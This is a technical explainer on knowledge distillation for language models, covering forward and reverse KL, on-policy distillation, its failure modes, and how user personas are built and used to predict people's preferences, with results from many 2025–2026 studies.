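Even with good traces, supervised fine-tuning only trains the student to continue the teacher's text, while a student working alone continues its own. This makes no difference as long as the student writes what the teacher might have written. But if it mistakenly writes "11 × 15 = 155", a line the teacher's traces hardly ever contain, training has done little to teach it what to write next. The student may well carry on without correcting the error, subtract 16 and answer 139.

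The risk grows with the length of the trace. If the student has a small, independent probability ε at each token of making an error that takes it outside the text it trained on, the probability of getting through T tokens without one is (1 − ε)^T. With ε = 0.001, that is about 90% for 100 tokens and about 0.5% for 5,355 tokens, the average length of DeepSeek's training samples.

In the worst case, the student never recovers. An error at token t then spoils the remaining T − t tokens, and for small εT the expected number of spoiled tokens is about

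ε × [(T − 1) + (T − 2) + … + 1] ≈ εT²/2

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, this gives about 5 spoiled tokens. If the student recovered immediately after each error, the number would be εT, or 0.1. Doubling the trace length doubles the number of spoiled tokens if the student recovers and quadruples it if the student doesn't. Real students fall in between, partly because long traces include some of the teacher's own false starts and corrections.

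*On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, argues for on-policy training mainly because of this compounding of errors. The post compares off-policy training to watching a chess grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into. It compares reinforcement learning to playing without a coach, where the beginner learns only who won, and on-policy distillation to having a coach who grades every move the beginner makes.

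### Forward and reverse KL divergence

To grade a move, the method needs a number for how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which comes in two directions. If the teacher gives token v the probability t(v) and the student gives it s(v), then

forward KL = Σ t(v) log[t(v) / s(v)]

reverse KL = Σ s(v) log[s(v) / t(v)]

Both sums run over all possible next tokens, and both are zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

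Suppose that after "11 × 15 =" only "155" and "165" are possible. The student gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the teacher 0.1 and 0.9. With natural logarithms, which give the result in units called nats,

reverse KL = 0.6 log(0.6/0.1) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.9) = 1.075 − 0.324 = 0.75

forward KL = 0.1 log(0.1/0.6) + 0.9 log(0.9/0.4) = −0.179 + 0.730 = 0.55

The large positive term in the reverse KL comes from "155", which has a high probability under the student and a low one under the teacher. In the forward KL it comes from "165", which has a high probability under the teacher and too low a probability under the student. Reverse KL therefore mainly penalises the student for producing outputs the teacher is unlikely to produce, while forward KL mainly penalises it for missing outputs the teacher is likely to produce.

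The difference becomes much larger when the student gives the right token almost no probability. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) gives the gradient for each token's raw score, which the model turns into a probability. If s(v) and t(v) are the student's and teacher's probabilities for token v, the gradient is s(v) − t(v) for forward KL and s(v) × (log[s(v)/t(v)] − reverse KL) for reverse KL. A negative gradient means training raises the token's score.

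For "165", the gradient is −0.50 with forward KL and −0.62 with reverse KL, so both correct the student about equally fast. If the student instead gives "165" a probability of only 0.001, the forward gradient becomes −0.90, while the reverse gradient shrinks to −0.009, about a hundredth as strong. A student trained with reverse KL can therefore hardly learn a token to which it gives very low probability.

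Ordinary supervised fine-tuning approximates forward KL, using one token sampled from the teacher in place of all its probabilities. A project with an open teacher can use the probabilities directly. Storing them all is impractical, since a Qwen3 model has 151,936 possible tokens at every position. Ghita and Desai (2026), in *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation*, found that the 15 most likely were enough. Their Qwen3 students lost no measurable accuracy on a broad reasoning test, and saving these values in advance cut the time per training step by 38%. The safe cutoff depends on the model family. Students from Nvidia's Nemotron Nano family did well with 131 tokens, but with 26 or fewer they failed to write the marker that closes the trace.

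### On-policy distillation step by step

In the recipe Thinking Machines Lab describes, the student first writes an attempt at a question. The teacher then computes, in a single pass over the attempt, the probability it would have given to each token. Each token v is scored as log t(v) − log s(v), where t(v) and s(v) are the probabilities the teacher and student gave it, and training raises the probability of tokens with high scores.

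If the student writes "155" in the example above, the score is log 0.1 − log 0.6 = −1.79. If it writes "165", the score is log 0.9 − log 0.4 = +0.81. The student writes "155" 60% of the time, so the average score is 0.6 × (−1.79) + 0.4 × 0.81 = −0.75, which is the negative of the reverse KL. Raising the average score therefore lowers the reverse KL.

The method doesn't need correct answers, which makes it attractive for learning preferences, where the only labels are noisy clicks. It does need the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote. In practice, this requires an open-weight teacher, usually one with the same tokenizer as the student.

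Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 400,000 of the OpenThoughts3 prompts, reaching 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised the score to 70%. The company estimates that reaching 70% by fine-tuning on more teacher text would take about 2 million prompts and 9 times as much computation as on-policy distillation, or 30 times as much if the text also had to be generated.

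Those ratios rely on an extrapolated 2-million-prompt run and leave out the first 400,000 prompts, which both routes need. With that stage included, the total saving is about 3.4 to 4.4 times by the company's own numbers. That is still a good return, but a project that hasn't yet done its supervised training should budget with this lower range.

The post also reproduces the Qwen3 team's comparison of reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation, both starting from a model that scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800.

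### When the student's own text helps

These comparisons change several things at once. Piskorz and colleagues instead separately varied whether the student or the teacher wrote the text, the direction of the KL divergence, and the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters). They distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama teachers into 1-billion-parameter students on medical, scientific and arithmetic questions. The best average accuracy was 72% with the student's text and 73% with the teacher's.

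The KL direction mattered more. Students trained with forward KL scored 71 to 73% regardless of who wrote the text or which of the two learning rates was used, while those trained with reverse KL scored between 35 and 72%. The learning rate largely determined how much the student forgot. Its average score on seven unrelated tests changed by at most 1.3 points at a learning rate of 0.00001, but fell by 11 to 14 points at 0.00005. Piskorz and colleagues found no sign that on-policy training protected earlier abilities once the other settings were equal, although other researchers had credited it with doing so.

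Training students on their own text (on-policy) helped with harder problems. Piskorz and colleagues trained students on an arithmetic puzzle with three numbers and tested them on one with four. The on-policy students scored 10 to 15% higher, but later reinforcement learning did not reliably preserve that lead.

Answer length may explain why the two sets of results differ. In the main experiments by Piskorz and colleagues, the teachers' answers averaged only 94 to 135 tokens, which left little room for errors to compound. Thinking Machines Lab used traces from a reasoning model, which are far longer. When Piskorz and colleagues tried mathematics questions with answers averaging 622 tokens, on-policy training with reverse KL performed best, though they ran each version only once and their students had at most 1.5 billion parameters.

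Traces about preferences are often short, like the argument about the fig tree, so off-policy training with forward KL and a low learning rate is a reasonable default for them, with on-policy training as a comparison.

### Skills but not facts

Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, separated knowledge from skill with invented arithmetic. Each "fact" was a table that assigned a randomly chosen digit to each pair of digits, so the student could not work out an entry from a rule. The "skill" was combining known tables in a branching calculation, when the student had previously combined them only in a straight line.

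After on-policy distillation with reverse KL, students from four base models averaged 79.10% on branching calculations of a shape they had not been trained on. With a teacher that lacked the skill, the same training left them at 0.72%. When the teacher instead had knowledge of extra tables, students answered only 13.12% of single questions about those tables correctly.

The reverse KL gradient explains most of this. A student that has never seen a table entry gives the right digit little probability, and the gradient then does little to raise that probability. Tang and Yang confirmed this by switching to forward KL on the student's own text, which raised recall of the new tables from 10.95% to 54.10% for a Qwen3 student and from 32.95% to 94.10% for a Gemma student. Using the teacher's text instead made almost no difference to recall.

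A test with real questions gave a similar result. One teacher had learned the answers to 809 questions about events in 2026 and got 84.55% of them right. On-policy distillation with reverse KL on the same questions lowered the student's score from 11.25% to 9.64%. With a different teacher, trained on competition mathematics, the same method raised the student's mathematics score from 17.41% to 23.88%.

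Anyone who wants the student to learn new facts should therefore start with supervised training on the teacher's text. Thinking Machines Lab first trained a Qwen3 model on a mix of chat data and its internal documents, which raised the model's score on questions about the company from 18% to 36% but lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation with the original model as the teacher then brought the scores to 41% and 83%.

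The same reasoning should apply to facts about a particular person, for example, that the man with the fig tree reads at length only when money is at stake. Nobody has tested this, but putting such facts in the student's input is safer than expecting on-policy training to store them.

### Runs that collapse

On-policy distillation can also fail outright. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on scores from a 4-billion-parameter teacher. By the end of training, 99.4% of the student's answers reached the 8,192-token limit, and 38% were severely repetitive. The teacher reached the limit in only 2.1% of its answers, and none were severely repetitive.

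The problem was how the teacher scored text it would never have written itself. Before training began, Cui and colleagues ranked the student's answers by the teacher's scores and found that long, repetitive ones ranked highest. This is plausibly because each token in a loop is easy to predict from the ones before, so the teacher gives it a high probability. Thinking Machines Lab shows a milder form of this effect in a question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The teacher gave low scores to the words that started the student's wrong line of thought but not to the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from them. The company calls reverse KL "unhackable" because a low value always means text to which the teacher assigns high probability, but the collapsed student shows that such text can still be useless.

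The loss fell smoothly and did not reveal the collapse, so developers also need to track answer length and repetition. Cui and colleagues found that excluding answers that hit the length limit from the loss raised average accuracy from 10.16% to 13.24%. Starting from a student that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning gave an accuracy of 16.38% and avoided the collapse altogether.

Distillation also succeeded with a different student and teacher, raising accuracy on three years of AIME problems from 20.9% to 37.1%. But when Cui and colleagues drew up to 1,024 answers per problem from the original student and checked them by hand, they found no problem that only the distilled student could solve. Distillation had made the student more likely to find answers it could already produce, given enough attempts.

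The difference in teachers may explain why this seems to contradict the new skill that Tang and Yang observed. The teachers in the successful runs were made by training the student's own starting model with reinforcement learning, so they may have had few new abilities to pass on, whereas Tang and Yang deliberately gave their teacher a new ability.

### Feedback that fades along a long trace

The teacher's scores also become less useful as the student's text gets longer. In *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested this by reversing prefix recovery, so that the student started each solution and the teacher finished it. As the student's part got longer, the 32-billion-parameter teacher reached the right answer less often and assigned less probability to its top choice of next token. It stayed much more confident when continuing its own text.

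An uncertain teacher gives similar probabilities to many tokens, so its scores barely distinguish good ones from bad. The student then gets little correction and drifts further from what the teacher would write. In training runs by Liu and colleagues, results improved as the maximum length rose from 3,000 to 9,000 tokens, levelled off around 16,000 and got worse at 39,000.

Their remedy adds a reward for tokens that leave the teacher more confident about the next token. It raised a 7-billion-parameter student's average over six mathematics and coding tests by 2.57 points. The student's score on AIME 2026 rose by 4.92 points when answers could run to 39,000 tokens. For most projects, a shorter token limit is simpler. Preference traces should rarely be long enough for this to matter.

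### Choosing a training method

On-policy distillation in this form is impossible without the teacher's probabilities. If they are available, the next question is whether the student's own attempts are worth scoring. A few hundred samples will show how many are complete and free of loops, and whether any are correct. In experiments by Cui and colleagues, a student that began at 20.9% accuracy improved steadily, while one that began at 0.2% collapsed. No study has located a threshold between them.

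The table lists a suggested starting point for each case. A student that has to learn new facts should first learn them through supervised training or forward KL, whatever the budget.

| Teacher's probabilities | Student's own attempts | Compute budget | Where to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not available | Mostly useless | Small or large | Supervised fine-tuning on correct teacher traces, including short ones if the student has 3 billion parameters or fewer |
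| Not available | Often useful | Small | Supervised fine-tuning, after checking a sample of traces with prefix recovery |
| Not available | Often useful | Large | Supervised fine-tuning on traces refined with the student's errors, then reinforcement learning if a program can check the answers |
| Available | Mostly useless | Small | Forward KL on teacher text, with the most likely tokens stored in advance |
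| Available | Mostly useless | Large | Supervised fine-tuning until the attempts improve, then on-policy distillation |
| Available | Often useful | Small | Forward KL on teacher text at a low learning rate, plus a short on-policy run if traces are long |
| Available | Often useful | Large | On-policy distillation with a length limit and a check for repetition, compared with forward KL on teacher text |

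## Describing a person so that a model can predict their preferences

A teacher model needs a description of a person before it can reason about what they would like. For the man with the fig tree, this could be his age and job, his scores on a personality test, the replies he picked earlier, or a short summary that a model writes from those picks.

### What each kind of persona costs

Demographic labels are the easiest to collect, since people can enter them in a sign-up form. PRISM, a public dataset in which people from many countries chatted with several models and rated the replies, includes labels such as age, gender, education, religion, ethnicity and location. Some of these labels are sensitive, and two men of the same age and job can still disagree about the fig tree replies.

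Personality scores require every user to complete a questionnaire. The best-known scheme, the Big Five, covers openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (2026) points out that standard questionnaires have known reliability, while systems that infer traits from behaviour give broad scores without evidence the person could review.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discern the Traits Influencing Your Preferences?*, gave a small Gemma model five preference statements before each four-way multiple-choice question. The model answered 29.25% of the questions correctly when the statements reflected a mix of traits and 63% when they all reflected the trait behind the question. But the researchers knew that trait in advance and built the dataset so that the correct answer expressed it. In a real project, developers have to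 guess which trait matters, and real preferences rarely follow personality this closely.

Past choices require no extra data collection if the service already logs them, but a new user has none. The log also contains everything the user asked about, including personal matters such as a mortgage. With some extra computation, a model can turn the log into a short summary that the user can read and correct. In a survey in *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026), over 80% of respondents said a model's label described their watch history very or extremely closely. Complaints were mostly about missing, outdated or repetitive interests, and interests inferred from sporadic viewing.

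A summary can also reveal things the user never typed, including answers to questions left off the sign-up form. In *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write personas from film reviews, shopping histories and survey answers. Claude also guessed 11 attributes of each person, including religion, political party and income, and its high-confidence guesses on one survey were right 81% of the time. Lee and colleagues did not release the individual personas because someone could use them to help re-identify the people described.

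*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares these options most directly. It tests how well OpenAI's o3 predicts choices in a 15% sample of PRISM when different information about the user is added to the prompt.

| Information about the user | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 62.42% |
| A self-description | 63.22% |
| Demographics | 63.34% |
| The user's own weights for qualities such as factuality | 63.63% |
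| A persona that o3 infers from past choices | 64.02% |
| The user's stated wishes about how the AI should reply | 64.24% |
| The persona, stated wishes and weights together | 66.17% |

No single kind of information added even 2 points. Asking users how they want the AI to reply worked about as well as inferring a persona, and is cheaper and less intrusive. Services should include this question in their sign-up form if they can.

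### How SynthesizeMe builds a persona

Many projects have only a log of choices. SynthesizeMe (Ryan et al., June 2025) turns such a log into a persona and a set of examples.

1. The model sees one of the man's past questions with both replies, but nothing else about him. It argues for the reply he might prefer and picks one. The program discards the argument if the pick is wrong.
2. The program does this ten times with random subsets of his choices. It tests how well each set of surviving arguments helps the model predict other choices of his, which it has held back, and keeps the best set.
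3. The model writes a persona from the arguments and choices in that set.
4. With the persona in its prompt, the model goes through his past choices again. After ten more trials, the program keeps the examples that best help it predict the held-back choices.
5. For a new question, the model receives the persona, the examples and both replies, and predicts which one he will pick.

Holding back choices should weed out arguments that were right by luck, but most users have too few choices for this to work well. Half of the Chatbot Arena users in the tests had seven recorded pairs or fewer. If the program holds back three, arguments no better than chance get all three right one time in eight. The probability of at least one perfect score in ten independent trials is then 1 − (7/8)^10, or about 74%, so a persona can pass this test and still be wrong about the user.

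Ryan and colleagues tested the method on PRISM and on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare replies from two unnamed models. They kept only pairs on which five model judges strongly disagreed. This removes the easy cases, which helps explain why judges without a persona score close to 50%. The table gives results for Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

| Method | Chatbot Arena, 8B | Chatbot Arena, 70B | PRISM, 8B | PRISM, 70B |
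|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, no personal information | 53.7% | 56.7% | 52.8% | 54.4% |
| Judge with demographics | not run | not run | 54.1% | 53.9% |
| Judge with persona | 57.4% | 53.7% | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Judge with examples | 55.1% | 62.0% | 54.9% | 57.8% |
| Judge with persona and examples | 57.9% | 62.0% | 53.3% | 57.0% |
| Fine-tuned reward model, no personal information | 68.3% | 71.5% | 64.3% | 63.5% |
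| Fine-tuned reward model with persona | 67.3% | 72.2% | 63.1% | 64.0% |

With the larger model, the gain came from the examples. The persona alone did slightly worse than no personal information, and adding it to the examples didn't help. The persona helped the smaller model more, especially when that model used persona-writing instructions that Ryan and colleagues had developed with the larger one. Those instructions raised the full method to 61.6% on Chatbot Arena and 55.2% on PRISM. The 95% confidence intervals for the judges are about ±4 points on Chatbot Arena and just over ±1 point on PRISM, so many of the smaller differences could be chance.

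The fine-tuned reward model outperformed every judge without any information about the user. It was trained on tens of thousands of choices by the same population, and that population's general preferences were apparently a better guide than a persona based on a few pairs. A project with that much data should train such a model first, as a baseline for evaluating personas.

The personas were also rather generic. PRISM users had written a sentence or two about what they most wanted from a language model, and Ryan and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to check whether each persona matched its user's statement. With the 70-billion-parameter model, 56.1% of personas matched their own user's statement, but 46 to 47% also matched a random user's.

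*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) later tested SynthesizeMe on choosing the best of 64 generated texts for users of Amazon, Yelp and Google reviews. SynthesizeMe achieved only 1 to 2% of the possible improvement over random selection, and a judge without the persona did no worse. More data seems to help, since each additional pair from a user raised accuracy by about 0.8 points in the original tests on Chatbot Arena.

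### P-GenRM: a new persona for each question

Zhang and colleagues object that SynthesizeMe gives each user one fixed persona, when the same person may want short answers while driving and more expressive ones in casual conversation. Their reward model, P-GenRM, writes a new persona for each question from the user's past choices. It then lists weighted criteria and scores both replies against them. In the fig tree example, it might infer that the man wants quick instructions for household jobs, give most of the weight to brevity and score reply A higher.

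To train it, Zhang and colleagues had o3 write such evaluations and kept those that passed rejection sampling. They fine-tuned a Llama model on these and continued with reinforcement learning, using the reward

R = 0.5 × P + 1.0 × O

O is 1 if the evaluation gives the higher score to the reply the user chose, and 0 otherwise. P is another model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how well the evaluation covers the user's explicit preferences, some of which were synthetic. When the evaluation picks the right reply, the reward is 1.0 if its reasons are unrelated to those preferences and 1.5 if it covers all of them. The last round of training focused on difficult pairs and used only O.

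On Ryan and colleagues' benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter version of P-GenRM scored 72.7% on Chatbot Arena and 65.3% on PRISM. A fine-tuned reward model of the same size with no personal information scored 67.2% and 63.3%. Averaging 16 evaluations for the user with 8 based on similar users raised P-GenRM's scores to 75.9% and 68.1%. With similar users alone, the scores fell to 66.9% and 57.7%, so the person's own history contributes.

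The persona's contribution is less clear. Zhang and colleagues tested removing each training stage but not removing the persona from the trained model, so the lead over the ordinary reward model could come partly from training it to reason. Fine-tuning on o3's evaluations alone gave only 66.8% on Chatbot Arena and 57.1% on PRISM, less than the model given no information about the user. Using o3 without further training gives a cleaner comparison. Its accuracy rose from 64.5% to 69.1% on Chatbot Arena and from 56.3% to 63.9% on PRISM when it inferred a persona and criteria first. With SynthesizeMe's fixed personas, it reached 67.7% and 58.5%.

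### Replies written to fit or miss a user's needs

Recorded choices are noisy, so nobody knows how close to 100% a perfect predictor could get. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, April 2026) avoids this problem by constructing its pairs of replies. (It is separate from the similarly named PersonalRewardBench by Ryan and colleagues.) Each of its 2,830 questions comes with a list of points that its user wants the answer to cover. Gemini-3-Flash wrote one reply that covers them and one that deliberately avoids them. For meeting the user's needs, human raters gave the replies that cover the points 4.8 to 4.9 out of 5 and the others 1.4 to 1.5.

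The best reward model, again Gemini-3-Flash, picked the right reply in 72.4% of pairs on arts, 75.9% on lifestyle and 75.5% on society. GPT-5.1 scored between 65 and 71%, and a fine-tuned model with SynthesizeMe scored between 58 and 62%. A judge that sees the user's actual list gets nearly every pair right, about 24 points better than the best model. Newer models may have narrowed this gap.

These scores are weak evidence of how well models use a persona, because the models didn't see one in the main test. They could still beat chance because many users want what most people want. The rejected replies were also a little less helpful in general, scoring 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5, compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the chosen ones. Gemini-3-Flash may have had a further advantage because it wrote the replies.

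Accuracy fell when Ma and colleagues added each user's past questions to the prompt. They then trained a separate model to turn those questions into a list of likely needs, which restored accuracy to its original level and often raised it higher. A list of needs seems easier for a reward model to apply than a raw history, at least when the history contains questions but no choices. It may also suit a teacher model, whose trace could then explain how each reply meets each need.

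### The wording of a persona can change the result

Developers also have to decide how to tell the model about the person, and this decision can change its answers. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) conveyed age, gender or ethnicity to seven models in six ways. In four of them, they gave a typical name or stated the attribute outright, in either the system prompt (the developer's instructions) or the user's message. In the other two, they added an earlier conversation written by a real person or a model.

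Across 1,666 questions on topics such as health, law and salaries, results with the different cues correlated strongly (0.91 to 0.96), but the conclusions about groups were very different. Of 24 combinations of task and attribute, 20 showed significant differences between groups when the user's message stated the attribute, 9 with real conversations and only 1 with names in the system prompt. On one health question, a Gemma model answered yes to a non-binary user but no to a woman or a man when the system prompt gave the user's gender. It answered no to all three when the users gave their gender themselves.

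Weeber and colleagues measured the advice models give people, not predictions of what people prefer. A persona project faces the same risk, because a stated attribute may affect a teacher's prediction even if it would have had no effect in a conversation. Generating a few hundred traces with two or three wordings of each persona would show how often the prediction changes with the wording, and traces where it does are poor training data.

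Part of a persona's effect can come from having any persona in the prompt, even the wrong one. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), an evaluator that couldn't see the user's profile preferred the reply written without the profile in 62.5% of comparisons. Showing the evaluator the true profile lowered this to 54.8%, a drop of 7.7 points. Scrambling the profile removed 57% of that drop, so about 4.4 points depended on having the right profile and the other 3.3 came from having any profile at all.

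### Details that the model invents

A longer persona may contain more of the model's assumptions. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) generated about a million personas with six open models. The simplest contained only age, sex, race and state, drawn from census data. For others, a model added income and occupation, and for some it also added political views and leisure activities. For the rest, it wrote a free description.

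The more the models added to the persona descriptions, the further simulated US elections drifted from the real results. When a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote free-form descriptions, the Democrats won every state in the simulated 2024 election. The drift also appeared for 2016 and 2020, elections that were probably in the training data. The personas became more progressive on other topics too, such as favouring environmentally friendly cars over cheaper ones.

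A persona that summarises someone's real choices is based on more evidence than one written from four census fields. But if the person's history covers only kettles, lasagne and mortgages, a teacher model that describes their politics is making it up. Persona-writing prompts often encourage this kind of invention. The prompt in *PRISM-X* (2026), for instance, includes the instruction to "infer unstated or hidden preferences". A safer prompt would require a past choice as evidence for every statement and allow a short persona when there is little evidence.

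### When extra attributes help

Accurate details about a person do not always help a model predict their preferences. In *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026) tested this with four surveys from the United States and Germany. From each survey, they chose ten questions on which respondents largely agreed and ten on which respondents differed widely. Six models then predicted the answers from personas with five attributes each.

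The personas worked better on questions that divided people, while models without a persona did better on questions with broad agreement. This is probably because a model's default answer is already close to the majority view. If nearly everyone gives the same answer, a persona's details can only push the model away from it, but if people disagree, the model needs details that distinguish them. In the preference task, almost anyone would reject a reply that recommends repotting the fig tree in boiling water, so a persona is more useful for choosing between a short answer and a long one.

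Fröhling and colleagues also compared ways of choosing the five attributes. Picking those that correlated most with the answers in existing survey data worked better than asking a language model which ones mattered, and the models often chose different attributes when asked again. A persona project can similarly check which user attributes correlate with the choices in its own log. But the study measured how well the predictions matched whole populations, and a better match there does not guarantee better predictions for individuals. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, a psychographic summary explained at most about half a percentage point more of the variance between people than demographics did.

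Sometimes a model ignores the persona because the persona was not useful during training. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) describes a recommender that takes a written profile of each user as input. When it had to rank one item the user liked among 99 others, it scored 0.542 at best, barely above chance, while ranking by popularity scored 0.697. The recommender had trained only on items users had chosen, so its training data contained no bad matches between a profile and an item. Preference pairs are better in this respect because each includes a reply the user turned down.

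### Better answers with worse reasons

A persona can improve the teacher's answers without improving the reasons it gives for them. *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues, EACL, March 2026) asked three models to label 500 social media posts as normal, offensive or hate speech, and to list the words that justified each label, called the rationale. It compared the labels and rationales with those of human annotators, first without a persona and then with 21 personas such as "Muslim" or "15-year-old".

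With Mistral-Medium, 11 of the 21 personas significantly improved the labels, but with Qwen3-32B, 16 made them significantly worse. No persona significantly improved any model's rationales, and several worsened them. On two less sensitive tasks, sentiment analysis and common-sense questions, personas did not significantly improve either labels or rationales.

The personas did change the longer reasoning that came before the labels. Asked to judge a post as someone with no formal education, gpt-oss-120B switched to ungrammatical English and called the post offensive. When asked to judge the same post as someone with higher education, it wrote about power dynamics and called the post hate speech. The model reproduced a stereotype of each group, and a student model trained on such traces would learn these stereotypes too.

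This is a serious problem for distillation because the usual filter checks only the answer. Suppose the teacher is told that the man with the fig tree is 68, and writes that he will choose reply A because older people find long texts tiring. He does choose A, so the trace passes the filter. His real reason may have been that he only reads at length about money, but the student learns a rule about age and will apply it to a retired botanist who wanted the section on root growth.

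A persona can make the teacher answer correctly more often and still make the dataset worse. Suppose it raises the number of traces with correct answers from 60 to 66 per 100, but the share of those traces that give a sound reason falls from a half to a third. Filtering for correct answers then keeps six more traces, but the number with a sound reason drops from 30 to 22.

Yang and colleagues studied highlighted words in hate speech, so whether personas have the same effect on written arguments about preferences has not been tested. A project can check this on its own data before training by reading a sample of accepted traces with and without personas and counting how many rely on something the person did or said. It can also give the teacher a different user's persona for the same question. If the argument barely changes, it did not depend on the details of the original user.

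## Distilling persona-conditioned predictions into a small model

Even with a good description of a person, the teacher has to reason from it to a prediction, and the student has to learn to do the same. OmniSimulator, which Chen and colleagues released in October 2026, is a well-documented example of the whole process. Its data come from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, its teacher is gpt-oss-120B, and its students are Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

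### A fixed form for the trace

Chen and colleagues sampled 200 Kuaishou users and took three months of each user's activity, including videos, live streams, adverts, shopping and customer service chats. They turned this into 13,389 prediction questions, each containing a short profile, the user's earlier activity and a description of what is on the screen. The task might be to predict whether the user will follow a video's author, how many seconds they will watch, or what they will write next to customer service.

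The built-in reasoning of Qwen3 models had barely helped with such questions, so the teacher's traces follow a scheme with five parts:

1. Name one or two traits that distinguish this user from ordinary users.
2. Infer the user's long-term interests, recent changes in taste, tiredness and mood from the history.
3. Compare all this with the content on the screen.
4. Say whether the decision is rational, meaning that it follows from the user's preferences and state, or random. If it is random, say so and don't invent a reason.
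5. State the decision in one sentence, which must match the answer that follows.

In one published example, a man in his thirties has started to skip most videos after 1 to 3 seconds, and the next video is almost nine minutes of commentary on a drama. The trained 8-billion-parameter student produces a trace that describes him as someone who likes entertainment but seems tired and impatient, and his decision as closer to random. It then predicts that he will watch for 6 seconds. He watched for 5 seconds, whereas the untrained model, answering without a trace, predicted 30.

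### Three ways of prompting the teacher

The teacher writes 16 traces for each question. How much it knows about the real outcome depends on the type of question.

For yes-or-no questions, Chen and colleagues left the outcome out of the teacher's prompt, because a teacher given the outcome tends to justify it. For watch times, the prompt gave a rough range containing the true value, since the teacher's unaided estimates were often sensible in direction but badly off in size. For customer-service messages, the prompt included the exact sentence the user wrote and told the teacher to reason towards it, because there are so many possible sentences that unaided sampling would have been slow and unreliable.

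About 15% of the traces (31,642 of 214,224) passed rejection sampling, covering 9,881 of the questions. For each of these questions, Chen and colleagues kept the passing trace with the highest average log-probability per token under the teacher. That left about 50 training examples per user.

Passing this filter is weaker evidence that the teacher predicted the answer when it has already seen part of that answer. On a yes-or-no question, the teacher still has to make a prediction, but if the prompt contains the full sentence, the teacher can pass by copying it.

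The range hint causes a milder version of the same problem. The man in the example had watched some videos for a long time and skipped many others. If the hint were "0 to 10 seconds", the teacher could write that he is tired. If it were "5 to 8 minutes", the teacher could cite his taste for entertainment and his earlier long sessions. Both traces would fit his history and could pass. But neither shows the student how to choose between the two explanations, which it must do when it is used without a hint.

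Three annotators checked 200 of the training traces for logic, completeness and relevance to the user's history. They accepted 93% of the traces for yes-or-no questions, 92% for watch times and 90% for messages. Traces written with the answer already known therefore looked almost as good as real predictions, so reading traces for plausibility is unlikely to reveal that a rationale was written after the fact.

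### What the traces added

Chen and colleagues tested the students on OmniBehavior, a benchmark the same group introduced in *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026). It covers another 200 Kuaishou users of varied ages and interests, none of whom appear in the training data. The table gives scores for the 8-billion-parameter student. The yes-or-no column averages four tasks, and the last column averages all six.

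| Training | Yes-or-no questions | Watch time | Messages | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.86 | 56.86 | 40.61 | 30.82 |
| Answers only | 22.60 | 57.94 | 41.38 | 31.62 |
| Free-form traces | 25.28 | 60.46 | 44.48 | 34.34 |
| Five-part traces, no rejection sampling | 28.85 | 61.72 | 47.52 | 37.44 |
| Rationales from an earlier method | 30.58 | 62.50 | 42.30 | 37.85 |
| Full method | 33.10 | 63.50 | 52.51 | 41.40 |

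Training on the answers alone added less than a point, although it used the same 9,881 questions as the full method. Adding the traces raised the score by almost ten more points. Rejection sampling accounts for about four points of the final score. Nearly half of the full method's advantage over the earlier method's rationales comes from the message task, the only one where the teacher had seen the whole answer.

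Smaller students gained about as much. The 4-billion-parameter student rose from 28.29 to 38.33, the 1.7-billion one from 25.29 to 36.39, and the 0.6-billion one from 22.25 to 33.50. The trained 0.6-billion student outscored the untrained 8-billion one and roughly equalled an untrained Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, a large Anthropic model from September 2025, scored 40.49. The 8-billion-parameter student scored 0.9 points higher, but this lead is too small to be strong evidence that it is better, especially as Chen and colleagues leave testing repeated training runs to future work. The student, unlike Claude, had also trained on thousands of examples from the platform. Still, the result suggests that a company with its own logs can replace a much larger general model with a small trained one for this task.

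Claude Sonnet 4.5 also graded the messages, including its own, and gave itself 54.26 and the student 52.51. Another judge, Qwen3.5-35B, scored the student slightly higher than Claude. On a sample of 50 messages, human raters gave the student 50.83 and Claude 51.41, a difference well within the margin of error. So using Claude as a judge probably did not distort the comparison much.

### Predicting too many likes

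Language models tend to predict that people will like, follow and buy far more than they do. The benchmark penalises this by scoring yes-or-no questions with F1, which combines precision (the share of "yes" predictions that are right) and recall (the share of real "yes" cases that the model finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a user likes 10 videos out of 100. A model that always predicts a like finds all 10, so its recall is 1, but its precision is only 0.1 and its F1 is about 0.18. A model that predicts 20 likes and gets 6 of them right has a precision of 0.3, a recall of 0.6 and an F1 of 0.4. On the benchmark's 100-point scale, the two F1 scores would be 18 and 40.

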